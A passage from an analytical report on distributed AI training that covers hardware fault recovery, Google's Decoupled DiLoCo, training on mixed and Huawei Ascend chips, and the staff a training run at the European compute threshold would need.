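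Some of this automation uses extra hardware in place of expertise. When ByteDance's software cannot tell which machine in a group is at fault, it removes the whole group, which can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are bad. Engineers test them later while training continues. Losing eight machines matters little to a company with 1,200, but an actor with 128 would lose 6% of its cluster. That actor would have to hold more spares or find the fault more precisely.

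About 11% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months were implicit failures, which give no indication of their source. Most of these failures were hangs, where training stops without an error message. ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to trace one hang by hand.

Slow chips are another implicit failure. A single slow chip can hold back thousands of others, as Meta found with Llama 3, and every machine then looks slow because all of them are waiting. Salpekar and colleagues find the slow chip by timing each exchange between chips, since the slow one joins last and spends the least time waiting. Their software runs this analysis continuously on tens of thousands of GPUs. It also finds the server responsible when a job hangs. In a test with about 1,500 injected faults that caused hangs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

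Silent data corruption is harder to catch. A faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the next exchange of gradients spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers used the parameters' position in the model to find the server that held them. Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only about 70% of such faults, according to Wan and colleagues.

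Engineers have turned part of this diagnostic work into procedures that others can copy. Meta runs the same training steps repeatedly on a server, with every source of randomness switched off, and compares the results. ByteDance uses group testing. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is corrupting data. The software splits them into six groups of four neighbours and repeats a small version of the training job on each group. The error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The software then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and the error appears in the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. About 1% of the failures in ByteDance's large jobs needed this test.

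Software bugs can be as hard to find as faulty chips. In a discussion that OpenAI published in 2025, engineers who had trained GPT-4.5 described a crash that occurred only once every hundred or even every thousand steps. A team could easily have dismissed it as random hardware trouble, but they traced it to torch.sum, a basic function for adding numbers in PyTorch, the standard open-source library for training models. OpenAI had written its own fast versions of most operations and used PyTorch's only in rare cases, so the faulty code seldom ran. Fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

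No restart procedure would have found that bug, because restarting made the symptom go away for a while. The engineers needed the judgement to treat a rare crash as a clue, which is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. The same group said that about half of the worrying signs in their training curves turned out to be harmless. But the bug is weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks, because a team that just restarted would have lost some machine time and might still have ended up with a working model. OpenAI's team also ran into the bug because of its own custom code. A team that used the standard library throughout would have different bugs, many of which other users would already have reported.

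### How Decoupled DiLoCo contains a failure

The methods described so far repair a synchronized run faster. Low-communication training can instead keep a failure in one place from stopping training elsewhere. Ordinary DiLoCo does not do this, because each merge waits for every learner. In April 2026, Google researchers published an asynchronous version of DiLoCo in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

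Its learners never wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared model and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. In Google's experiments it worked as follows:

1. Each learner trains on its own data at its own speed and reports its progress to the syncer after every step.
2. The syncer divides the model into 24 fragments and merges one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn comes round every 24 steps.
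3. For each merge, the syncer waits only for a quorum, a minimum number of learners. Google set the quorum at one.
4. If there is time to spare, the syncer holds the merge open for a short grace window so that more learners can contribute.
5. The syncer merges the fragments it has received, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies of that fragment and continue.

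A learner that breaks down misses some merges. In later merges, the syncer weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. Suppose two learners have each taken 24 steps since their last update, one with 100 tokens per step and the other with 50 because half its chips are down. (Real steps cover far more tokens.) Their weights are 2,400 × 100 = 240,000 and 1,200 × 50 = 60,000, so the damaged learner counts for a quarter as much as the healthy one.

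After a long absence, a learner requests a fresh copy of the model from a healthy learner. It stores any updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them once the copy is complete, and rejoins. The other learners keep training throughout.

The researchers estimated the effect on goodput with a simulation in which each chip failed once a year on average. At that rate, a chip in a cluster of 1.2 million would fail every 26 seconds.

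| Setup | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One synchronized learner | 72% | 27% |
| One synchronized learner that can shrink and regrow | 88% | 58% |
| Eight independent learners | 98% | 88% |
| Sixteen independent learners | 99% | 93% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 27% with 88%. Comparing 58% with 88% is fairer, because Google's ordinary training can already drop a failed section and continue with fewer chips. The simulated failure rate is about six times higher than Llama 3's but close to that of Meta's 1,024-GPU job.

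As a rule of thumb, *M* learners achieve about the same goodput as a single learner with 1/*M* as many chips. In the table, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total reach 88%, as does one adaptable learner with 150,000. Splitting up a run therefore brings little benefit to an actor with only a thousand chips in total, if it can restart quickly and only has to worry about broken chips. Splitting would help it more if a whole site lost power or its network link, because the other sites could continue.

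The real experiments were far smaller than the simulation and used thousands of chips at most. The researchers imitated failures by removing part of the batch, so the model's quality reflects actual training but the goodput does not. A five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with eight learners and the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 across seven text tests, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary run without failures. That run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/300 of the European threshold.

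Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The researchers call a comparison of this kind "somewhat contrived" in their paper, since a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

In the Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, groups of GPUs still exchange gradients at every step, but when one group fails, the rest drop it and continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs in 12 groups, a failure stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes instead of ten. With one failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would spend three of those minutes stopped, seven running with 11 groups and eight running with all 12. Its effective training time would rise from 44% to (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18,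 or 80%. This estimate rests on a single short experiment in which the researchers stopped one group on purpose.

### How far the software replaces experienced staff

Both designs handle chips that stop working, and Google's also handles chips that slow down. Neither solves the problems that took Meta and OpenAI longest to diagnose. Google's simulated chips disappear or run at different speeds, but they never return wrong numbers. If a real chip did, its learner would send the errors to the syncer, which would merge them into the shared model. A bug like the one in torch.sum would affect every learner, since they all run the same code.

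Separate learners might make some faults easier to find. If one learner's loss rises while the others' keep falling, the fault is probably at that learner's site. In a single synchronized run, the error spreads to every chip at the next step, so the loss no longer shows where the fault is.

New software also introduces faults. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure to stop their cluster for about a minute and a half, but it stopped for three minutes because of two unforeseen problems. A bug triggered an unnecessary reconfiguration, and a system that smooths out changes in power consumption reacted badly when all the GPUs paused at once. Each added about 45 seconds. The engineers had already removed many other bugs by simulating the full cluster on ordinary processors, a cheap method that a smaller team could copy.

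The ideas behind such software are public. Google published its algorithm step by step, but its system runs on Pathways, the company's own software for coordinating large numbers of chips. Anyone without Pathways would have to write or adapt a substitute. ByteDance's recovery system has about 40,000 lines of code and depends on the company's internal job scheduler, although it collects some of its diagnostic data with openly available tools. Building something similar takes good programmers, but most of the work is general large-scale systems engineering and does not require experience training models.

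Small organisations have already managed a simpler version of this problem. Covenant-72B kept training when some of its peers were absent, and INTELLECT-1 added new machines partway through, though both runs were far below the European threshold.

Silent corruption is therefore the hardware fault most likely to defeat an inexperienced team, though a small cluster would not encounter it often. Meta found seven corrupting servers in a job that used about 57 million GPU-hours, judging by its reported failure rate. A run at the European threshold would use 6.2 million GPU-hours, so it would have about one such server on average if its hardware were as good as Meta's. Older or poorly maintained chips would probably produce more. A team with 128 servers could test them all overnight using the published methods, but only if somebody suspected a fault.

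## Training on mixed or unfamiliar chips

Software that replaces a broken machine with a spare assumes that the two are identical. An organisation that has to take whatever chips it can get cannot count on having identical machines. Its chips may come from several generations of one vendor's products, or from a vendor whose software its engineers have never used. Both situations are called "heterogeneous hardware", but they require different skills. The reports of serious trouble concern the unfamiliar vendor.

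### What goes wrong when chips differ

Chips that work on the same training step have to finish together, so any difference in speed leaves the faster chip idle. Differences in memory make this harder to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* puts Nvidia's B300 at 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second with 279 gigabytes of memory, and Huawei's Ascend 950PR at 1 quadrillion with 128 gigabytes. Suppose an engineer splits a model between these two chips, and every layer needs the same amount of memory and arithmetic. If she fills both memories, the B300 is idle for 78% of each step. If she gives the B300 ten times as many layers, both chips finish together, but the 950PR uses only 28 of its 128 gigabytes.

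Different chips also give slightly different answers to the same sum, because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Vendors' compilers, which turn code into instructions for a chip, choose different orders.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, list further causes, such as different approximations for functions like exponentials. Their report covers models that China Telecom trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 32-bit arithmetic, they suggest tolerating an error of 0.0001 when summing fewer than 2,000 numbers and 0.008 when summing 200,000. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limits are 0.004 and 0.2.

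Random errors of this size probably do little harm in low-communication training, where the learners drift apart anyway because they train on different text. Errors that always push in the same direction are more dangerous, and faults in a vendor's software can cause them.

### Mixing generations from one vendor

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo, the method whose central syncer merges the learners' changes without waiting for all of them, on a mixture of its own chips, called TPUs. Four learners ran on TPU v5p and four on a second type, which is v5e in the text of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* but v6e in its results table and in Douillard's announcement. Together the learners trained a two-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens.

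The researchers varied the number of chips per learner to allow for the different memories, which left the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest. They then added an artificial 10% variation in speed and compared three rules for merging:

| Rule for each merge | Goodput | Average on text tests | Average on vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
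| Merge after one reports and a short grace window passes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging as soon as one learner sent its changes kept every chip busy but damaged the model, because most merges then included only one learner's changes. Waiting up to one step let other learners join the merge, and the model's quality recovered.

The syncer's token weighting reduces a learner's weight more for using smaller batches than for taking fewer steps, because the weight is proportional to the number of steps but to the square of the tokens per step. Suppose a learner is 18% slower than another and takes 82 steps while the other takes 100. If their batches are the same size, its weight is 82% of the other's. If it instead kept pace by processing 18% less text per step, its weight would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, of the other's. The researchers give the same amount of text more weight when a learner processes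 it in fewer steps, presumably because larger batches give less noisy gradients.

An actor could do without most of this engineering. Waiting for all eight learners wasted only 16% of the machine time, so an owner willing to let the run take about a fifth longer could use that simplest rule. A wider gap in speed would waste more time, though the owner could narrow it by putting more chips in the slower learners. The test was also tiny, at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/32,000 of the European threshold, and both types of chip ran on one company's software.

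Each DiLoCo learner holds a complete copy of the model, so a site without enough memory for one cannot take part. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that avoids this limit by splitting the model into stages of a few layers each and assigning several machines to every stage. An ordinary pipeline has one machine per stage and runs only as fast as the slowest machine, so if three machines can process 10, 10 and 4 batches a minute, the pipeline processes 4.

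SWARM sends each small batch to whichever machine at the next stage has the least accumulated processing time, so a machine that is twice as fast receives twice as much work. If a machine stops responding, SWARM sends its work to another machine at the same stage. Machines can also move from an underused stage to an overloaded one by downloading that stage's layers.

Machines in a pipeline have to exchange data constantly, but they send less data per unit of arithmetic as the model's layers get wider. Arithmetic grows roughly with the cube of a layer's width, and traffic with the square. Doubling the width takes about eight times the arithmetic and four times the traffic, so the same chips need about half the bandwidth to stay busy.

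Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model whose layers shared one billion parameters; without sharing, it would have had about 13 billion. They used Nvidia's T4, a low-power chip, on rented machines that the provider could reclaim at any time and that were connected at less than 200 megabits per second. The experiment tested training on unreliable machines and slow links more than training on a wide mixture of chips.

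Epoch AI judges that good engineering can overcome the problems of an unequal network, and SWARM is one of its two examples. This seems right for chips that share one vendor's software, because SWARM's code is public, Google has published its merging rules, and a load-balancing mistake mostly wastes time. Neither piece of work covers what to do when the software is unfamiliar.

### What a new vendor's software demands

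Nvidia's CUDA software underlies most open work on large models. Huawei's Ascend chips come with their own compiler, library of operations and program for communication between chips. Huawei also offers MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch.

Parts of moving training code from Nvidia GPUs to other chips are easy. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for text and images that was trained entirely on Ascend chips with code first written for GPUs. One compatibility module redirected every call to Nvidia's software, so the developers did not have to rewrite those calls. They did have to deal with a different set of available operations, combined operations that expected their inputs in another form, and a shortage of memory on each chip, which became the main limit on their training setup.

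Compatibility software also tends to be incomplete. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) covers inference, or running a finished model. It describes the Ascend add-on to vLLM, a popular inference program, as a separate, fast-changing codebase that offers only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, with a gap that varies by version.

Liu and colleagues found a fault that a less careful team could have missed. Before a run on thousands of chips, they trained the same model on two hardware platforms and found that the loss diverged. When they gave both platforms identical data, settings and starting parameters, the first loss matched, so the model's predictions were right. The results differed once the chips computed gradients and updated the model. The engineers compared stored intermediate values and traced the difference to weight decay,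 a routine shrinking of the parameters during training, which the software on the two platforms applied inconsistently.

Liu and colleagues' procedure is easy to copy. They started with a tiny model on one chip, then added chips and parameters until the mismatch reappeared. However, the procedure needs a trusted run on familiar hardware for comparison. A team that owned only the unfamiliar chips could check single operations against ordinary processors, as Liu and colleagues also did, but would find it harder to check a complete run. In a run that mixed vendors, a fault like this would make some learners add a small error to the shared model at every merge, without any error message.

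### DeepSeek's reported failure on Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia after it released R1 that January, but it could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek then trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference.

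The newspaper's account relies on unnamed sources. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) mentions three. The passage reproduced in OODAloop's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* cites one person "with knowledge of the situation", who blames the Ascend trouble for most of the delay. SiliconANGLE (2025) also cites a named expert, Ritwik Gupta of the University of California at Berkeley, but he said only that people think Huawei's software is inferior to Nvidia's. The coverage mentions unstable chips and slow links between them but does not explain the failures in technical detail.

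If the story is true, inexperience is a poor explanation. DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-V3, and its parent is the trading firm High-Flyer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes High-Flyer as a leader among trading firms in data-centre engineering, and cites a report that it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022.

### The runs that worked

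Other teams have reported success on Ascend, some of them before the DeepSeek story appeared. Huawei's researchers described training large models on the chips in two May 2025 papers, *Pangu Ultra MoE* and *Pangu Pro MoE*. China Telecom followed with the TeleChat3 series and then with Xing 4, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TeleChat to Xing4*. The developers pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model in the Xing 4 series on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips.

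In June 2026 Shenzhen's city government claimed a narrower success for a team there, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. It said the team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training is the shorter stage that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published in July, probably describes the same project.

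| Model | What the team did on Ascend | Evidence | Huawei's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu models | Trained them | Developer's reports: *Pangu Ultra MoE*, *Pangu Pro MoE* | Developer |
| DeepSeek R2 | Tried to train it, without a successful run | Unnamed sources, via The Decoder | Engineers on site |
| TeleChat3 | Trained the series from start to finish | Developers' report: Liu and colleagues | 17 of the 54 authors |
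| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Post-training only | City government, via James | Led the team |
| Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | Pretrained it | Developers' report: *TeleChat to Xing4* | Partner |

The evidence for these successes comes from named authors and detailed reports, which makes it better than anonymous sourcing, but the authors all had an interest in showing that Chinese chips work. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) notes that China Telecom had not disclosed its training efficiency, its failure rates or a comparison with Nvidia hardware. Outsiders can download and test TeleChat3, but its parameters don't show which chips trained it. Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (June 2026) that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training.

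A model's published size can also mislead readers about how much compute its training took. TeleChat3's 105-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only 4.7 billion parameters for each token. If it processed all 15 trillion tokens that RCR Wireless reports for the series, its training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to Covenant-72B's total and about 1/24 of the European threshold.

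### Experience, vendor support or time

DeepSeek had experienced staff and Huawei engineers on site, but it reportedly still failed. One difference in the successful cases is that Huawei's engineers worked with the team longer and more closely. China Telecom's developers had built several earlier generations of models, and 17 Huawei employees co-authored the TeleChat3 report. Six of those names reappear on the Xing 4 report eleven months later. DeepSeek, by contrast, had a few months between R1's release in January and the launch it had planned for May.

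A vendor knows its products and can also change parts of them that customers cannot. In one case from Liu and colleagues, Ascend chips kept slowing down during training because very short operations, which are common in mixture-of-experts models, triggered a power-saving mode. The team changed the threshold for that mode in the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, and training on 4,096 chips ran 25–30% faster. A skilled customer might have found the cause alone but would probably have needed Huawei to fix it.

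The China Telecom teams also designed their models to suit the Ascend 910C, which is strong at large matrix multiplications and weaker at smaller supporting operations. The Xing 4 developers therefore chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. *SLAI T-Rex* suggests that DeepSeek's designs suit the chip less well. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the operations for sparse attention, which processes each token using only selected parts of the earlier text, took about a quarter of the computing time, during which the arithmetic units were mostly idle. Something similar may have happened with R2, but there is no public evidence of it.

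The effects of time and vendor support are hard to separate because Huawei was involved in almost all of these runs. Huawei's software may also have improved between early 2025 and late 2026, which would make DeepSeek's attempt easier to repeat. Intern Lumina U2 might show what a team can do with less help, but it is unclear how much Huawei contributed. The sample is also skewed toward successes, because companies publish those, while failures become known through leaks. DeepSeek could also go back to Nvidia, whereas a team without that option might have continued for another year and succeeded.

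Some of the vendor's knowledge is now available without help from its staff. In September 2026 Huawei released the pretraining and post-training code for its openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Liu and colleagues built a tool that chooses how to divide a model among thousands of chips. The tool took half a day, compared with about seven days for experts, and its plan made the training step slightly faster than theirs did.

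*SLAI T-Rex* reports that post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an open-source recipe used 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed, and that the team's own tuning raised this to 34.22%. A team that used the public recipe without further tuning would have needed about three times as much machine time. But the recipe worked from the start, whereas DeepSeek reportedly could not finish a run.

### Buying outside the normal market

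An actor cut off from normal purchasing is more likely to have to train on mixed or unfamiliar chips. Vendors and large cloud companies can supply thousands of identical new chips, often with support. A buyer that cannot use these suppliers has to accept smaller lots of whatever is available, which may include several generations or a brand it would not have chosen. If it is also hiding the run, it can't easily bring in the vendor's engineers.

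A small actor outside China seems more likely to face mixed chip generations than unfamiliar chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even within China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. A small actor elsewhere would probably end up with older Nvidia chips, which run the most widely known software, and could combine them using published methods, though this would take extra time. The Chinese organisations best placed to obtain many Ascend chips, such as state programmes and big companies, are also the most likely to get Huawei's help. Unfamiliar chips would be the biggest problem for a smaller organisation, in China or one of the few other countries Huawei supplies, that had Ascend chips but no Huawei engineers.

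## How many people have run such training, and how many a run needs

Even with public recipes and familiar chips, somebody has to choose the settings, restart the machines and track down the faults. Whether enough people can do this depends on three numbers: how many have already run multi-site or low-communication training at scale (the experienced pool), how many one run needs (the crew), and how many could learn the work within about a year (the trainable pool).

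Suppose 40 people in the world have flown a certain aircraft, an operator needs two pilots for it, and thousands of licensed pilots could qualify on it within months. The small number of experienced pilots would not stop the operator from flying it.

### The names on public runs

Nobody keeps a register of these engineers, but most developers name the contributors in their reports. *Covenant-72B* has nine authors, and the INTELLECT-1 report has twelve. Douillard credits ten leads and core contributors on Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions.

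For the other two runs, the count below uses the researchers named on a paper in place of the run's staff. The first run is Consilience, which Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes as the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time. The paper on its optimizer, DeMo, names three researchers. The second run is by Pluralis, a research lab that trains models with many outside participants. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in favour of decentralized AI, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips, from high-end machines down to gaming cards. One of the lab's papers names at least eight researchers.

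| Run | Organisation | Date | Parameters | People counted | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 12 | Authors of the report |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 | Authors of its optimizer |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | September 2025 to early 2026 | 72 billion | 9 | Authors of the report |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Google | Published April 2026 | 12 billion | 10 | Leads and core contributors |
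| Pluralis's run | Pluralis | June 2026 | 8 billion | At least 8 | Authors of a Pluralis paper |
| **Total** | | | | **At least 42** | |

No name appears on more than one of these five lists, but names do repeat once the research papers behind the runs are included. Google's three earlier DiLoCo papers have 31 author places filled by 20 people, six of whom are among the ten core contributors in the table. The SparseLoCo paper lists four authors, all of whom also appear on *Covenant-72B*. The Covenant team had already trained models of one to eight billion parameters, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, so counting runs instead of people would count the same engineers several times.

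A broader count of 88 people also includes the two operations staff and twelve advisers whom Douillard thanks, and everyone who wrote the papers on long-distance training that *Covenant-72B* cites. Some of them only contributed an idea or a calculation, and others worked on far smaller models, so 88 overstates the number who have run such training at scale.

The table also omits a claimed run that would be its largest. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, stated in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. It announced this while Covenant-72B was in the news, and it had an obvious interest in being first. It also promised to retrain the model in public and release every checkpoint, which would let outsiders judge the result. If the claim is right, one more team, perhaps ten people, has experience with such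 training.

Nobody seems to have announced a completed multi-site run of this size since June 2026.

### People whom the count misses

The largest gap is the staff of companies that train across their own sites. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company trained it across several clusters because no single one had enough computing power. He said this in the recorded discussion where its developers described the torch.sum bug, extracts of which were published by Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. Google also trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centres.

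Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how many people worked on the links between sites. If each had 300 people on a model, and one in ten dealt with multi-site training, that would add 60 people and more than double the count of 42. These are guesses, but they suggest that most people with this experience work for large companies and are missing from lists like the one above. Engineers at large companies have worked at a larger scale than any start-up, but probably over much faster links than a low-communication run would use.

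The start-ups' experience is with weaker models. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks a little old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects, but the benchmark scores support his assessment.

The count also leaves out people who wrote the software that the teams used. Covenant's peers, for instance, did not connect to one another directly but exchanged compressed updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service. The team therefore did not have to build a network that could cope with dozens of unreliable home or office connections, because Cloudflare's engineers had already solved that problem for other customers. Those engineers have rare skills, but a team can rent the service without hiring them.

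At least 70 peers contributed machines to Covenant-72B over the whole run, and an average of 24.4 were active in each round. The organisers call 70 a lower bound because they counted registration numbers on the blockchain, and a number can pass from one owner to another. But 70 could also overstate the number of people, since one person might hold several registrations.

An operator had to keep the chips working, download text in advance and upload an update every round. Software did much of the supervision by testing whether a sample of updates lowered the model's loss, ranking the peers, and scaling each update so that none could dominate the merge. A few more peers were active than the run needed, so when one dropped out, another took its place.

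Seventy operators have learned to keep a learner running, but they have not chosen an outer learning rate or decided what to do when the loss stops falling. An owner with many sites would need such operators at every site. They are much easier to find than the people who designed the run, since anyone with the right chips could join this run.

### How large a crew one run needs

In the same recorded discussion, published by OpenAI in April 2025, members of the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a model of GPT-4's class. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. If the team's estimate holds for anyone with the right chips, a covert run of that size would need only five to ten people.

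Press coverage has paired this estimate with a remark that GPT-4 originally took hundreds of people, which would mean that the work had shrunk by more than 90% in about two years. But Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes with quotations from the recording, says it was GPT-4.5 that took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". If the notes are right, OpenAI was comparing a new and much larger model with an old one that it already knew how to train, which is weaker evidence that the work shrinks quickly.

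The ten people would have many advantages over an outside team. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before training started, and its model designers and systems engineers worked together for six to nine months before the launch. They carried out several very large trial runs to reduce the risk and built monitoring systems that help engineers tell a faulty chip from corrupted data or a bug in the training code. The ten could use all of this from the start, along with data that others had cleaned and data centres that others kept running.

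To take invented but plausible figures, 200 people working for a year supply 200 person-years of labour, and ten people working for six months supply five. The small team then does one-fortieth of the work and gets the rest from existing code, tools and memory. Nobody has publicly tested the estimate of ten people, which was given in conversation by people who would have picked the ten from among the most experienced engineers in the world.

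The public runs are a better guide to what an outside team needs, because none of these teams had OpenAI's code. Their author lists have nine, ten and twelve names, close to OpenAI's upper figure. These teams were also inventing methods, so a team that repeated a published run might need fewer people. But their largest run used about a twentieth of the computation at the European threshold, and a run at the threshold might need more. Some authors may not have helped run the training. *Covenant-72B* lists nine authors, but two of them work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and also wrote the SparseLoCo paper, so their main contribution may have been the method.

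Conventional projects have much longer author lists. China Telecom's TeleChat3 report has 54 authors, and the Kimi K2 report, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 170. Those developers also collected data, tested the models, adapted them for users and prepared them for release. An actor interested only in crossing a threshold could skip some of this work, but one who wanted a useful model would have to do most of it.

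The length of the run also sets a minimum crew size. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays. At the speed assumed earlier, a run on 1,024 chips would need that cover for about eight months to reach the European threshold. With two or three more people to watch the loss and choose settings, and another two to maintain the software, the crew comes to nine or ten. Fewer could do it if they accepted idle machines at night. A bigger cluster would finish sooner, but even OpenAI's staff found operating GPT-4.5 "at the edge of what we could keep up with".

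A team starting from public code would probably need about ten people, give or take a factor of two. Each site would also need technicians, most of whom would not need experience training models.

A dispute in 2026 seemed like a possible test of how much a network could do without the people who built it. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April 2026, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Those who stayed then planned a trillion-parameter run, which BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls a wager that the network's reward system matters more than the people who built it.

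The successors changed the task, however. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, participants now submit competing models, and whoever has the model with the lowest loss collects all the rewards until somebody beats it. A contestant could train an entry in one building, so a success would be little evidence of whether a multi-site run can do without its designers. The project began with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, about a thousandth of its target size.

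### Pay as a sign of scarcity

If very few people could do this work, employers should be paying them a lot, and in 2025 some offered to. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, reportedly told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that such offers were for a few senior people.

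Pay on this scale depends on how much computing power the employer has as well as on how rare the skill is. An engineer who raises goodput from 90% to 92% gets about 2.2% more training from the same chips. That gain is worth about $110 million a year to a company that spends $5 billion a year on training, but only about $330,000 to an actor spending $15 million on a single run. The large company will almost always outbid the small actor for her, though the small actor may manage perfectly well with a goodput of 90%.

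The high pay offers are evidence that the best engineers are scarce, since even very valuable work would not pay so well if many people could do it, but they show little about the engineers a covert run would need. Frontier companies compete for people who can make a new kind of model work or make an enormous cluster slightly more efficient. A team repeating a published method needs only competent engineers, and no public pay figures seem to distinguish engineers competent in low-communication training from others who train models.

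Funding is a noisier signal. In 2026 Prime Intellect raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Under30CEO's *AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up With Prime Intellect's Raise*. The valuation can't be used to price the skill of the twelve people credited on the INTELLECT-1 report, because the company also sells tools and computing power to other firms and reports revenue of nearly $100 million a year. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's digital currency fell by about 15%. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of the engineers or to the quarrel that drove them out.

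Start-ups' ability to staff their runs is better evidence than Meta's reported offers. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis all found people when the whole sector had raised only about $145 million. They could not have done so if every competent engineer cost as much as Meta was said to be offering.

The budgets of the lower tiers suggest the same. Ten engineers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, and the 6.2 million GPU-hours for a run at the European threshold would cost about $15 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. An open firm in the second tier, with a budget of $100 million, could pay for both. If the run needed ten people at $10 million each, wages alone would take the whole budget, and the shortage of skill would amount to a shortage of money.

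### Recruiting a crew or training one

A small experienced pool holds an actor back only if the actor can neither hire from it nor train people outside it. Let *n* be the crew, *r* the experienced people who would accept the job, and *t* the people the actor could train in time. The actor can staff the run when:

*r* + *t* ≥ *n*

If *n* is 10 and one in twenty of the 42 people in the table would accept an offer, then *r* is 2 and the actor has to train eight others. If nobody accepts, it has to train all ten and will probably need longer. The size of the experienced pool affects the answer only through *r*, and a large *t* can make up for an *r* of zero. This calculation treats people as interchangeable, but two experienced leaders with eight beginners would probably do better than ten beginners, and might do better than five experienced people who had never worked together.

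The people most likely to be able to switch to distributed training are those who already train large models in one place. They know the optimizers, the software and what a healthy loss curve looks like. If twenty organisations each employ fifty such people, there are a thousand of them. Fifty per organisation seems reasonable given that Kimi K2's author list has 170 names, though many of those people will have worked on data or testing. Programmers with experience of other large computer systems could fill some of the remaining places on a team.

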